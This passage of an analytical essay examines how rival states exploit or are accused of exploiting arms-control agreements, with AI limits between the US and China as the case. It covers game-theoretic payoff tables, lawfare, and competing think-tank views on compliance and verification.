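# How competing states exploit AI safety norms and treaties

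## How a state can turn an agreement to its advantage

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said at one point in the interview that the promise covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only the launch of a "major military operation". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), mentions no military agreement, only a remark by Xi that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The understanding came with no published means of checking it, and nine days after the meeting Udinmwen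 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

Agreements of this kind are a form of arms control, in which states agree to limit making, holding, testing or using weapons or military technology. Rival states have long made such agreements and have often tried to gain from them. AI is hard to limit because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contrasts AI with landmines and missiles on this point.

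### Treaties, norms and pledges

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. A pledge is a government's public promise that has no legal force, and the Shenzhen understanding is at most a pledge. CNAS also counts tacit agreements, in which rivals hold back without saying so, as a form of arms control.

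A state complies with an agreement when it does what the agreement requires, whatever its reasons. A state that doesn't want a forbidden weapon gives up nothing by complying, so its compliance is poor evidence of how it would behave under a limit on something it did want.

Verification is how parties check on one another, for example through satellites, inspections, data exchange or technical records. It need not be formal. According to CNAS, each side essentially needs to see enough of what the other is doing, and ordinary intelligence work is sometimes sufficient. Weapons that a state can develop in secret, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, may require a formal regime.

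### Four manoeuvres

A state exploits an agreement when it uses the agreement to gain an advantage over a rival in a way that the rival did not accept and that defeats the purpose both gave for signing. For example, two invented states, Arden and Borland, might agree that neither will train an AI model above a fixed amount of compute, meaning the chips and processing used to train and run such models.

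The simplest way to exploit an agreement is to violate it secretly, as when Arden trains a larger model than the agreement allows in an undeclared data centre. The advantage lasts as long as the violation stays hidden. It is largest when the violator can prepare a breakout, a fast move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond. Germany and Japan both cheated on their arms-control commitments between the world wars (Maurer 2018, *The Purposes of Arms Control*).

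A state that circumvents a rule still complies with its wording. Arden trains a dozen models, each just under the limit, and links them into one system that does the work of a model above it. An inspector who measures training runs will find no breach, and Borland can complain only that Arden has defeated the rule's purpose.

A state can also seek an advantage before anyone signs, by proposing rules that constrain a rival more than itself. Arden has few advanced chips but many engineers, so it proposes a limit on chips and none on staff. Maurer describes two ways to do this. One is to set stricter limits for the rival, as the United States and Britain did when they held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. The other is to set equal limits on a technology that is more useful to the rival, which is harder to notice because the terms are the same for both parties.

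The last manoeuvre uses procedure, such as vetoes, definitions, accusations and the choice of forum. Borland asks for an inspection. Arden blocks it under a consensus rule, which lets any one party stop a decision, and then lodges a complaint against Borland. A real case involves a draft treaty against weapons in space, which Russia and China had promoted for years. In August 2018, at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, the US delegate responded by accusing both countries of developing and testing anti-satellite weapons. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Law as Force in Hybrid Warfare* treats the speech as a deliberate legal operation that derailed the Russian and Chinese agenda, but it also treats the accusation as true. Such conduct can be hard to judge, because a state may make an accurate accusation mainly to defeat a proposal, and governments may propose a ban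 on weapons they are building.

States often combine these methods. In selective compliance, a state follows the parts of an agreement that suit it and breaks or weakens the rest, usually by using several of these methods at once.

### Conduct that resembles exploitation

Governments accuse each other of cheating more often than they cheat, because at least three other kinds of conduct look much the same from the outside.

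Governments can sincerely disagree about what they promised. For example, they may differ on whether a human is "involved" in a decision when an officer approves a list of targets that a machine has drawn up. An interpretation is probably sincere if the government announced it before signing and accepts it even when it disadvantages its own forces. One that first appears after an accusation deserves suspicion. Simple rules leave less room for such disputes, and CNAS gives the bans on gas and on permanently blinding lasers as examples of limits that everyone can recognise.

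A state may also be unable to comply. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities from the air. In wartime they showed restraint at first, but abandoned it once they found how poorly the limits suited the way submarines and aircraft fought. To judge such a case, one would look at whether the government reported the difficulty, asked for more time or let others see the problem before it failed. It also counts in a state's favour if parties with opposed interests failed to comply at the same point.

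Ordinary bargaining for advantage is the hardest of these to separate from exploitation, because there is no clear line between it and proposing lopsided rules. Maurer treats advantage as one of three lasting purposes of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued more than one at once. All the signatories of the interwar naval treaties sought an advantage within the agreed limits. One argument for doing so is that if some states are more prone to war than others, limits that favour the peaceful ones make war less likely. A weakness of this argument is that nearly every government considers itself peaceful.

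Bargaining differs from exploitation in that the other side can see the terms and may refuse them or ask for something in return. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, permits "dazzlers" that blind a soldier temporarily, so armies can lawfully get much the same battlefield effect. Using dazzlers doesn't circumvent the ban, because the gap was part of the agreement. A lopsided proposal becomes exploitation when the state proposing it hides the effect or never intends to comply. To help judge this, an observer could check whether that state accepts amendments that even out the burden, whether it already follows the rule at home, and whether it still supports the proposal after a different state takes the lead. Direct proof of intent is scarce. Maurer points out that historians still struggle to judge Cold War negotiations because they lack Soviet documents.

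### Why the same pledge can hold or fail

Whether a state wants to exploit a pledge depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose Arden and Borland have each promised to hold back from some military use of AI, with no inspectors and no penalties. Each chooses in private whether to restrain itself or build. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is Arden's payoff and the second is Borland's. Higher numbers are better.

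A prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | Borland restrains | Borland builds |
|---|---|---|
| Arden restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Arden builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Arden does better by breaking its pledge of restraint and building, whatever Borland does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Borland restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if Borland builds. The same holds for Borland, so both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. The pledge doesn't change these payoffs, so it doesn't change what either state chooses unless they expect to deal with each other long enough for later punishment to outweigh the gain from breaking it.

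An assurance game differs in a single respect. Each side now likes mutual restraint best, ahead of a lead over its rival:

| | Borland restrains | Borland builds |
|---|---|---|
| Arden restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Arden builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Borland restrains, Arden gets 4 by restraining as well and 3 by building. Once both expect restraint, neither has a reason to cheat, and the pledge holds without enforcement. Mutual building is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build gets 2 by building and only 1 by restraining. Arden's choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to Borland restraining. Restraint has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for Arden, and building has one of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above one half. If restraining alone would be disastrous, with a payoff of −5 instead of 1, *p* must be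 above seven-eighths. Two states that sincerely want restraint can still fail to achieve it when being deceived would badly harm them, and this is when verification is most valuable.

Statements of intent alone do little to raise *p*. In both tables, Arden is better off if Borland restrains, whether or not Arden plans to build, so Arden has good reason to say it will restrain even if it intends to build. The two states may also rank the outcomes differently. If Borland ranks them as in the first table, it will build, and Arden will have to build too, even if it would have preferred mutual restraint.

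Much of the disagreement about AI is over which payoff table is right. The answer depends partly on relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Someone who thinks a lead in AI would decide the balance of power will assign the highest payoff to building while the other side waits. That payoff is lower for someone who thinks uncontrolled AI endangers whoever builds it.

### Lawfare and legal warfare

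Military lawyers call some of this conduct "lawfare". Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general, used the word in a 2001 essay to mean the use of law as a weapon of war. Dunlap (2009) defined it more fully as "using—or misusing—law as a substitute for traditional military means". The term is neutral, as Dunlap insists in *Lawfare 101* (2017), and it fits American practice too. Early in the war in Afghanistan, the United States kept commercial satellite images of the country from its enemies by contracting to buy them.

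In *Lawfare: Law as a Weapon of War*, the legal scholar Orde Kittrie divided lawfare into two types. Instrumental lawfare uses legal tools to achieve what force might otherwise have achieved, as the satellite contract did. Compliance-leverage disparity lawfare takes advantage of a situation in which law constrains one side more than the other. In an example from Dunlap's account of the 1991 Gulf War, US aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed to be a command centre and where the families of Iraqi officials were sheltering. Pictures of the dead led the United States to almost stop bombing central Baghdad, although Dunlap judged that the attack had broken no law. Dunlap adds that some adversaries have since tried to stage such incidents.

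China has an official doctrine of legal warfare, or *falu zhan*. Smith (2025) argues that China already uses lawfare systematically, while the United States and its allies have no formal definition of it. In 1996 President Jiang Zemin told Chinese experts that "we must be adept at using international law as a weapon", according to *Sue the Bastards*, the Washington Examiner's review of Kittrie's book. The Heritage Foundation's *Winning Without Fighting* reports that regulations of December 2003 instructed the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, to wage legal, psychological and public opinion warfare, known together as the "three warfares". In May 2026 a US Air Force institute released a translation of a 619-page Chinese training text from 2004. According to The Washington Times (2026), the text advises officers to choose laws that favour China, to expose obligations that embarrass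 its opponents, and to start legal warfare before the fighting begins.

The significance of this is open to dispute. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes legal warfare more mildly, as building the legal justification for China's actions and signalling its intentions, which most foreign ministries also do. The texts are good evidence that Chinese officers study law as an instrument of conflict, but weak evidence about arms control. The historical case that The Washington Times cites is China's claim to a 12-nautical-mile territorial zone while it shelled the island of Kinmen in 1958, which concerned territory rather than a weapons treaty.

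Lawfare also only partly overlaps with the four manoeuvres. Procedural obstruction is lawfare, but a state that breaks a treaty in secret is hardly using law. The contract for satellite pictures was lawfare, but it exploited no agreement. Eric Chang, cited in an article in the online magazine Lawfare, complains that writers have stretched the word's meaning almost beyond recognition.

### Four views of AI agreements

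Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI limits handicap the states that obey them. They say China favours such limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else, and because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make the United States comply. They want the United States to act alone and deny its rivals chips, software and talent.

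People on the opposite side fear something close to that recommendation. They think AI safety rules protect the countries already ahead, and that those countries can present defending their lead as concern for everyone's safety.

A third view is that rivals can keep to limits that both want and can verify. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy essay *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* bases this on self-preservation, since no responsible country wants a catastrophe. The essay describes, in effect, an assurance game.

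Others think pledges nobody can check are still worth having. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) come close to this view in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They would limit talks between the two governments to a modest exchange of technical practice and leave arms-control bargains aside. CNAS (2026) urged Trump to build on Xi and Joe Biden's 2024 promise that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

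These views differ largely on questions of fact. Have states gained by cheating on arms treaties? Do treaties change what states do, and do they bind democracies more tightly than autocracies? Who would gain from the AI rules that each government proposes? Can anyone check limits on AI without exposing secrets? A practical question is whether better-designed treaties would be harder to exploit. There is also now a short record of AI commitments to examine.

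## The view that AI limits handicap the states that obey them

The fullest case against AI agreements comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that has long criticized nuclear arms control. On 13 July 2026 it published a paper by Michaela Dodge, who studies arms control at the institute, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They call AI arms control a disastrous mistake. They expect China to cheat while American institutions make the United States comply, and they argue that nobody could inspect AI work well enough to catch the cheating. They also argue that joint bodies to govern AI would spread the technology to China.

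### Enforcement at home

If the United States and China agreed to limit how large a model anyone may train, the limit would presumably become a rule for companies in the United States, and a company that broke it would risk a fine, a lawsuit or an employee talking to a newspaper. Dodge and Hochberg expect American firms to obey "more or less". They say members of China's ruling Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms disobeyed. They see the same pattern in trade, where they say China uses agreements to enter foreign markets while its government prevents others from enforcing those agreements against it.

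Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, calls this "compliance asymmetry" and says courts are only one cause. She argues that American governments follow what they see as the spirit of a treaty as well as its letter, and that checks and balances make it nearly impossible for the United States to cheat deliberately. Legislators who believe a treaty has dealt with a threat are also less willing to fund weapons against it.

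Dodge adds that democracies respond slowly when the other side cheats, because a government that has presented a treaty as an achievement doesn't want to tell voters the treaty has failed. In 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, yet the United States stayed in the treaty until 2019. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, warned in the 1960s that detecting a violation is not enough, because whether the violator gains depends on how others respond.

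One of Dodge's examples suggests that courts may matter less than she and Hochberg suppose. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the 1990s and the Senate then rejected it, but the country has kept to its terms ever since. Dodge says that Russia and China did not restrain themselves in the same way and can now produce new warheads more easily. The United States stopped testing without a court forcing it to, either because of politics and habit or because it judged that it could manage without tests. If it could manage without them, it gave up less than Dodge thinks.

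She leaves out a benefit of American openness. China can follow congressional hearings, budgets and lawsuits, so it can be much surer of American compliance than the United States can be of Chinese compliance. In an assurance game, where each side likes mutual restraint best, this would make Chinese restraint more likely. American openness helps China cheat only if China would rather build regardless of what the United States does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dodge and Hochberg assume that it would, since they expect China to join an agreement only if its leaders see a comparative advantage in doing so.

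A democracy can also leave a treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. The handicap lasts until the complying state discovers the violation and acts, so its size depends on how long that takes.

### Inspecting AI work

Dodge and Hochberg object that inspectors can count missile launchers but have nothing comparable to count in an AI model. The same system can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. Military and commercial AI use the same technology, and companies keep their models secret. Dodge and Hochberg also say that a state which stops working on a weapon learns less about it and may then be worse at recognising what a cheating rival has done.

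A note in the paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the comparison with inventories, working from ideas that one of the authors had developed in conversation with it. That section is better read as argument than as evidence, and it is in some tension with the paper's recommendation that Washington deny China advanced chips, including "chips already in the wild", and access to computing over the internet. A government that could do this would know a good deal about where large amounts of compute are and who is using them, which is information an inspector would also want.

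People who hold this view can reasonably reply that export controls can slow a rival even if it evades some of them, whereas a treaty that one side evades restrains only the other. Checks that are good enough for export controls might therefore be too weak for a treaty.

### Who gains from a halt

Dodge and Hochberg's other reason for expecting China to exploit a treaty is that it is behind the United States. But a simple calculation shows that a state that is behind doesn't gain merely because everyone slows down. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chris McGuire put China eight months behind in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led US policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank.

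Measure capability in months of progress at the present pace, and put the best American model at 20 and the best Chinese one at 12. Assume for now that both countries advance at the same speed unless a rule stops them. After 12 months the results are:

| Rule for 12 months | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Nobody may pass today's best model; both comply | 20 | 20 | 0 |
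| Each side stops where it stands; both comply | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Either halt; only the United States complies | 20 | 24 | −4 |

If the ceiling were set at the leader's level, Chinese labs would catch up after eight months and then stop, erasing the American lead without anyone cheating. If each side stopped where it stands, the lead would remain. A general slowdown would also preserve it. At half speed, the two countries would reach levels of 26 and 18, still eight apart, and China would need twice as long to close the gap.

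Dodge and Hochberg's claim about slowing down holds only if the rule lets the trailing state continue or if that state cheats. Cheating is a real danger because it would turn an eight-month deficit into a four-month lead. If every state complies, who gains depends on how the rule is drafted, and the United States could protect its position by insisting on a halt that also stops the trailing state.

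China might refuse to sign an agreement to halt AI development. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to use threats to get a mutual one. China has the most reason to reject the halt that best preserves the American lead. A compromise could let China advance for four months before stopping, which would leave the United States four months ahead.

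These figures depend on an uncertain estimate of the American lead. By September 2026 McGuire put it at six months to a year, while the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, interviewing him for the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, spoke of three to six months. A 12-month ceiling at the leader's level would erase any of these leads if Chinese labs kept up their pace, but they might slow down. McGuire says the labs depend on American computing power and train on the outputs of American models, and during a halt there would be no new American models to copy.

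### Shared governance and Atoms for Peace

Dodge and Hochberg worry about cooperation as well as limits. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to pool nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use under an international agency. Dodge and Hochberg say that some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They fear that the global AI body China has proposed would similarly pass technology to China and its allies, while delaying the leading country.

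Atoms for Peace offered technology to promote civilian nuclear work, so it is a fair warning about any AI body that trains engineers or shares models. It has little bearing on an agreement to stop training models above a certain size, which transfers no technology. Even as a warning about sharing, it is incomplete without an estimate of how many of the weapons programmes that drew on it would have succeeded anyway.

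McGuire also thinks Beijing sees AI talks chiefly as a way to obtain technology. When US and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in 2024, the Chinese side complained about export controls, a subject McGuire would keep off the agenda.

### Gray's paradox

An older, more general argument underlies these. In *House of Cards*, a 1992 history of arms limitation, the strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control has never worked because it cannot. He argued that states want to limit each other's weapons when they fear war, but the hostility behind that fear also makes them unwilling to give up weapons they might need. When the hostility fades, they can agree easily, but by then an agreement hardly matters. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official now at the same institute as Dodge, observes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control with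 Britain or France. He thinks the United States cannot get useful agreements from Russia or China because both want to overturn the international order it is trying to preserve.

If the paradox holds for AI, states were able to reach the Shenzhen understanding only because it required little of them. Dodge and Hochberg think the problem is even worse for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a state that limited its military AI would also limit its economy.

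Gray's conclusion is harder to accept than his point that treaties don't remove the reasons for a rivalry, because the conclusion requires hostile states to have no important interest in common. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they agreed to set up a hotline and ban some nuclear tests. Fear of war seems to have made those agreements easier to reach. McGuire, who does not favor an early deal with China, notes that US-Soviet negotiations had produced nothing of substance before the crisis.

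A follower of Gray could reply that the 1963 agreements limited nothing either side badly wanted. Dodge even suggests that arms control probably prolonged the Cold War by steering competition away from fields where the United States was ahead. But if every agreement that rivals keep is dismissed as unimportant, no evidence could count against the paradox. It can be tested only if someone decides beforehand which limits would be important. Bauer sums up the paradox as "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible", but judges that arms control is still useful, partly because its role has changed and expanded. It now includes exchanging information as well as cutting arsenals, and rivals may want to exchange information even while they keep arming.

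### Talking without signing

Some people who share these fears still want the two governments to talk. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which appeared a week before the Beijing summit, recommends regular dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but no binding limits. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, fears that a party to a binding agreement could leave openly and build while the others are still adjusting, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty, or stay in and build secretly, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. It argues that AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage, so nobody could tell a research programme that complied from one that didn't.

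R Street was also uneasy that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side. It worried that finance officials would agree to binding commitments just to have a result to show from the summit.

This is a sensible place to draw the line if courts and regulators are what make democracies keep their commitments, since they cannot enforce a conversation. It gives less protection if Dodge is right about nuclear testing, where the United States restrained itself without a treaty in force. The United States might do the same with a voluntary AI norm while China ignored it. R Street would need to explain why an informal commitment wouldn't become a one-sided habit. Trachtenberg also accepts talks but expects less from them, and thinks they may only reveal more disagreements.

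### Widening the gap first

McGuire does want an agreement eventually. He accepts that both countries would suffer if, say, terrorists used an AI model to develop a biological weapon. But he thinks China won't bargain seriously while it believes it can catch up. He therefore proposes "maximum pressure", in which Washington would close the loopholes in its export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24 months. China could then conclude that even modest limits on American AI were worth having, and would agree to limits of its own.

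A longer lead would let the United States halt AI development with less risk of falling behind China. If it started 24 months ahead, it could stop for a year while China kept going and still lead by 12 months.

The difficulty with McGuire's argument is compliance. He writes that any agreement reached now would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it, yet he expects a weaker China to comply because it would fear "detection and reprisal". China would have little reason to fear detection if cheating couldn't be detected. His answer is that the United States would have superior AI models, and presumably he means that they would strengthen its intelligence services. That could be true, but he doesn't explain how a better model would find a hidden training run.

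He could defend the idea without assuming that detection is certain. If China gains *G* from an undiscovered breach, loses *L* if caught, and is caught with probability *d*, then on average it loses more than it gains by cheating when *dL* is greater than (1 − *d*)*G*, or equivalently when *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). A chance of detection above one in ten is enough to deter if the loss is nine times the gain, but it must be above one in two if they are equal. Imperfect intelligence could therefore be sufficient, provided the punishment was severe and China believed it would follow.

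But a wider gap could also raise *G*. McGuire says that fear of falling further behind mainly drives Chinese AI policy, and a country two years behind may have more to gain from a secret breakthrough than one eight months behind. As for *L*, Dodge complains that democracies rarely punish violators. The United States took five years to leave the INF Treaty after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months, and at that rate they would double fifteen times in five years. McGuire's plan requires Washington to respond much faster than Dodge thinks it ever has.

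McGuire supports the plan with historical evidence in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or after one had decided it could not win. His main example of a side conceding is the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev had already concluded that his country couldn't afford the race. The treaty is also evidence against the idea that an autocracy will accept only terms that favour it.

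Most of the treaties on McGuire's list, however, were made when the two sides were at parity. SALT I froze missile numbers in 1972 while the Soviet Union had more missiles. Washington could accept that because it had more warheads per missile, which the agreement did not limit. Judging by this record, letting China catch up might lead to a deal as readily as holding it back. McGuire rejects that course because it would mean relying on Chinese goodwill afterwards. This is a serious reason, but it is based on his view of China, not on the history of treaties. All his cases also involve the same two rivals, so they only weakly support any general rule.

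### What would confirm or weaken this view

If compliance asymmetry is real, autocracies should have been more likely than democracies to break limits on weapons they wanted, and should have gained militarily before anyone penalized them. Democracies should have kept complying even after they had good evidence of cheating. It would count against this view if democracies had secretly violated limits, or if autocracies had kept burdensome ones for decades. It would also count against the view if an American government dropped an AI commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, because the view assumes that American institutions would prevent this.

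Someone could refute the claim about inspection by showing how to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one without the owner's cooperation. The method would not need to work every time, as the deterrence calculation shows, but it would have to catch a violator before the violator gained its advantage.

China's conduct is harder to interpret, partly because the critics describe it differently. Dodge and Hochberg say that China strongly prefers arms control on AI because it plans to sign and cheat. McGuire says that China distrusts arms control and has long refused substantive limits with the United States. A government that expected to gain from breaking a treaty should be eager to sign one, so China's reluctance counts against Dodge and Hochberg's account. They could answer that China wants broad rules and shared technology but not limits that anyone could check. If so, China should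 support such rules and sharing but resist verifiable limits, even those that would bind the United States equally. McGuire's account can be tested separately, by whether China becomes more willing to accept limits as the American lead grows and less willing as it shrinks.

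## The view that AI safety rules protect the countries already ahead

McGuire treats China's distrust of arms control as an obstacle for American policy to overcome. Many Chinese strategists think the distrust is justified because, as they read history, the strongest state proposes limits when those limits will keep it strongest. On this view, Washington uses the language of safety to protect its lead in AI. Poorer countries fear that a few states will write the rules and everyone else will need permission to use the technology.

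### Arms control as a "struggle"

*The Science of Military Strategy*, in its 2013 edition from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, makes this charge about nuclear arms control. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, translated passages to accompany the group's *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015). The book describes arms control as a "struggle" and says that the large nuclear powers in particular use it as "an important means of fighting for and protecting nuclear superiority". It advises China, whose forces were then small, to take part only with great caution and to build up its forces first so that it can negotiate from strength. McGuire gives the United States similar advice.

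The book also credits arms control with saving money and helping to prevent nuclear war. Later Chinese writing is more suspicious of it. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) surveyed a decade of this writing and found that many strategists saw American calls for nuclear talks as a trap to lock in American superiority. China then had a little over 200 warheads and the United States about 3,800, so a freeze would have made that gap permanent. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists also believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

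The Chinese government sets out its own position in a 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. In it, the government accuses a "certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority. It also says that a handful of countries with a "small yard with high fences" mentality restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". "Small yard with high fences" is a version of the Biden administration's description of its export controls.

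The white paper endorses the position of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, that agreements against the spread of weapons should be universal and non-discriminatory. In 2021 China and like-minded states proposed a UN General Assembly resolution that called for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. The Assembly adopted it and has since adopted it twice more. China has its own reasons for speaking on these countries' behalf, but the votes suggest that many of them share the complaint.

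Chinese commentators have applied the same suspicion to AI. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain Chinese technology. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a more specific theory among Chinese observers that the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is narrow and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming.

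### Two plans for the atomic bomb

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it and the Soviet Union each proposed to abolish them. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American proposal, and Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines | States ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months |
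| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | States work out a system of control |
| Punishing violators | No state has a veto | The great powers keep their veto |
| Position in between | Only the United States has the bomb | The United States has disarmed and no inspectors are at work |

Each government could defend its proposed order of steps as prudent. The Americans didn't want to disarm before they could see what was happening inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets didn't want to open their mines and factories while the Americans kept their bombs. But each plan also made the other side bear the risky part of the transition.

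Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, interprets the Baruch Plan as an attempt to freeze the American lead. He interprets the Eisenhower administration's approach to a nuclear test ban the same way, since a ban would have stopped the Soviets from catching up in test data. He thinks the early American proposals failed because their purpose was too obvious. However, the Soviet Union might have refused any plan that ended its bomb programme, which was already under way and tested its first bomb in 1949.

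Both plans were open bargaining, not exploitation. An AI treaty could raise the same problem if it required inspections of data centres before it limited the leading country's models. A trailing state would then have to accept inspections while the leader kept its advantage, as the Soviet Union would have under the American plan of 1946.

### Equal terms in the ABM Treaty

American negotiators later learned to seek an advantage through equal limits. Maurer's main example, in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, is the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. He links each of the three purposes of arms control to a theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and militarism want disarmament because it weakens both. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first seek stability by limiting them. Those who blame aggressive states want an advantage over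 them.

Missile defences worried the advocates of stability because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, wanted a ban as soon as possible. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build the defences because they thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce much better ones than the Soviets could. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system called Safeguard, with a dozen major sites.

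Congress then upset Laird's plan. In August the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they wouldn't get their 12 sites soon, while nothing would stop the Soviets from building. They began to favour a strict treaty because it would limit Soviet defences to the level Congress would fund. This brought them into agreement with Rogers and Smith on the terms, though for a different reason.

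In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted the idea. Congress soon looked readier to pay for more sites, and the Pentagon tried to change the offer to four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers. The final treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one.

The Pentagon got more of what it wanted in the treaty's details, which permitted some testing and research on more exotic defences. A total ban would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their test programme. American officials also insisted on a clause that let a party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also embraced the treaty as a basis for deep cuts in offensive weapons, so it came to serve all three purposes. By the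 late 1990s many of those who wanted an advantage thought the technology was ready. Russia refused to loosen the limits, and in December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave.

Maurer finds a similar pattern in two other agreements. The INF Treaty left the United States free to develop the air- and sea-launched missiles in which it was stronger. START I, signed in 1991, required the Soviets to dismantle half of their heavy intercontinental missiles, a type the United States didn't have.

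Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, argues that the United States should deliberately tailor any limits on AI to its own advantage. He advises Washington not to limit technologies in which it has a decisive lead, and to seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate. The Chinese observers think they see almost exactly this pattern. Maurer was advising the government, not describing its AI policy, but a Chinese official who read him would have some reason for suspicion.

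An equal limit on AI could also favor the country already ahead. If the United States and China agreed to freeze the AI systems they were using but did not limit research, the country with the better laboratories could prepare its next system during the freeze and then withdraw from the agreement.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 explicitly treats its parties unequally. Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear material. In return it gets a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

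Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states made a more precise promise than the nuclear states did. Inspectors can find out whether a non-nuclear state has diverted plutonium from a reactor. Article VI, which covers disarmament, requires only negotiations and sets no deadline, so nobody can point to a date on which a nuclear state broke it. More than half a century later, all five of the treaty's nuclear states still have their weapons. India, which never joined, has called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The nuclear states reply that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. This partly answers the criticism, but it doesn't show that any of the five intends to give up its last weapons.

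China belongs to the privileged group. Its white paper says that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament. This position suits China because it can delay its own disarmament. Meanwhile, the Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads.

An AI agreement on this model would let a few countries train the most powerful systems in return for sharing the benefits and restraining themselves later. The other countries would have good reason to ask them for measurable promises with deadlines.

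### Chip controls as rules for rivals

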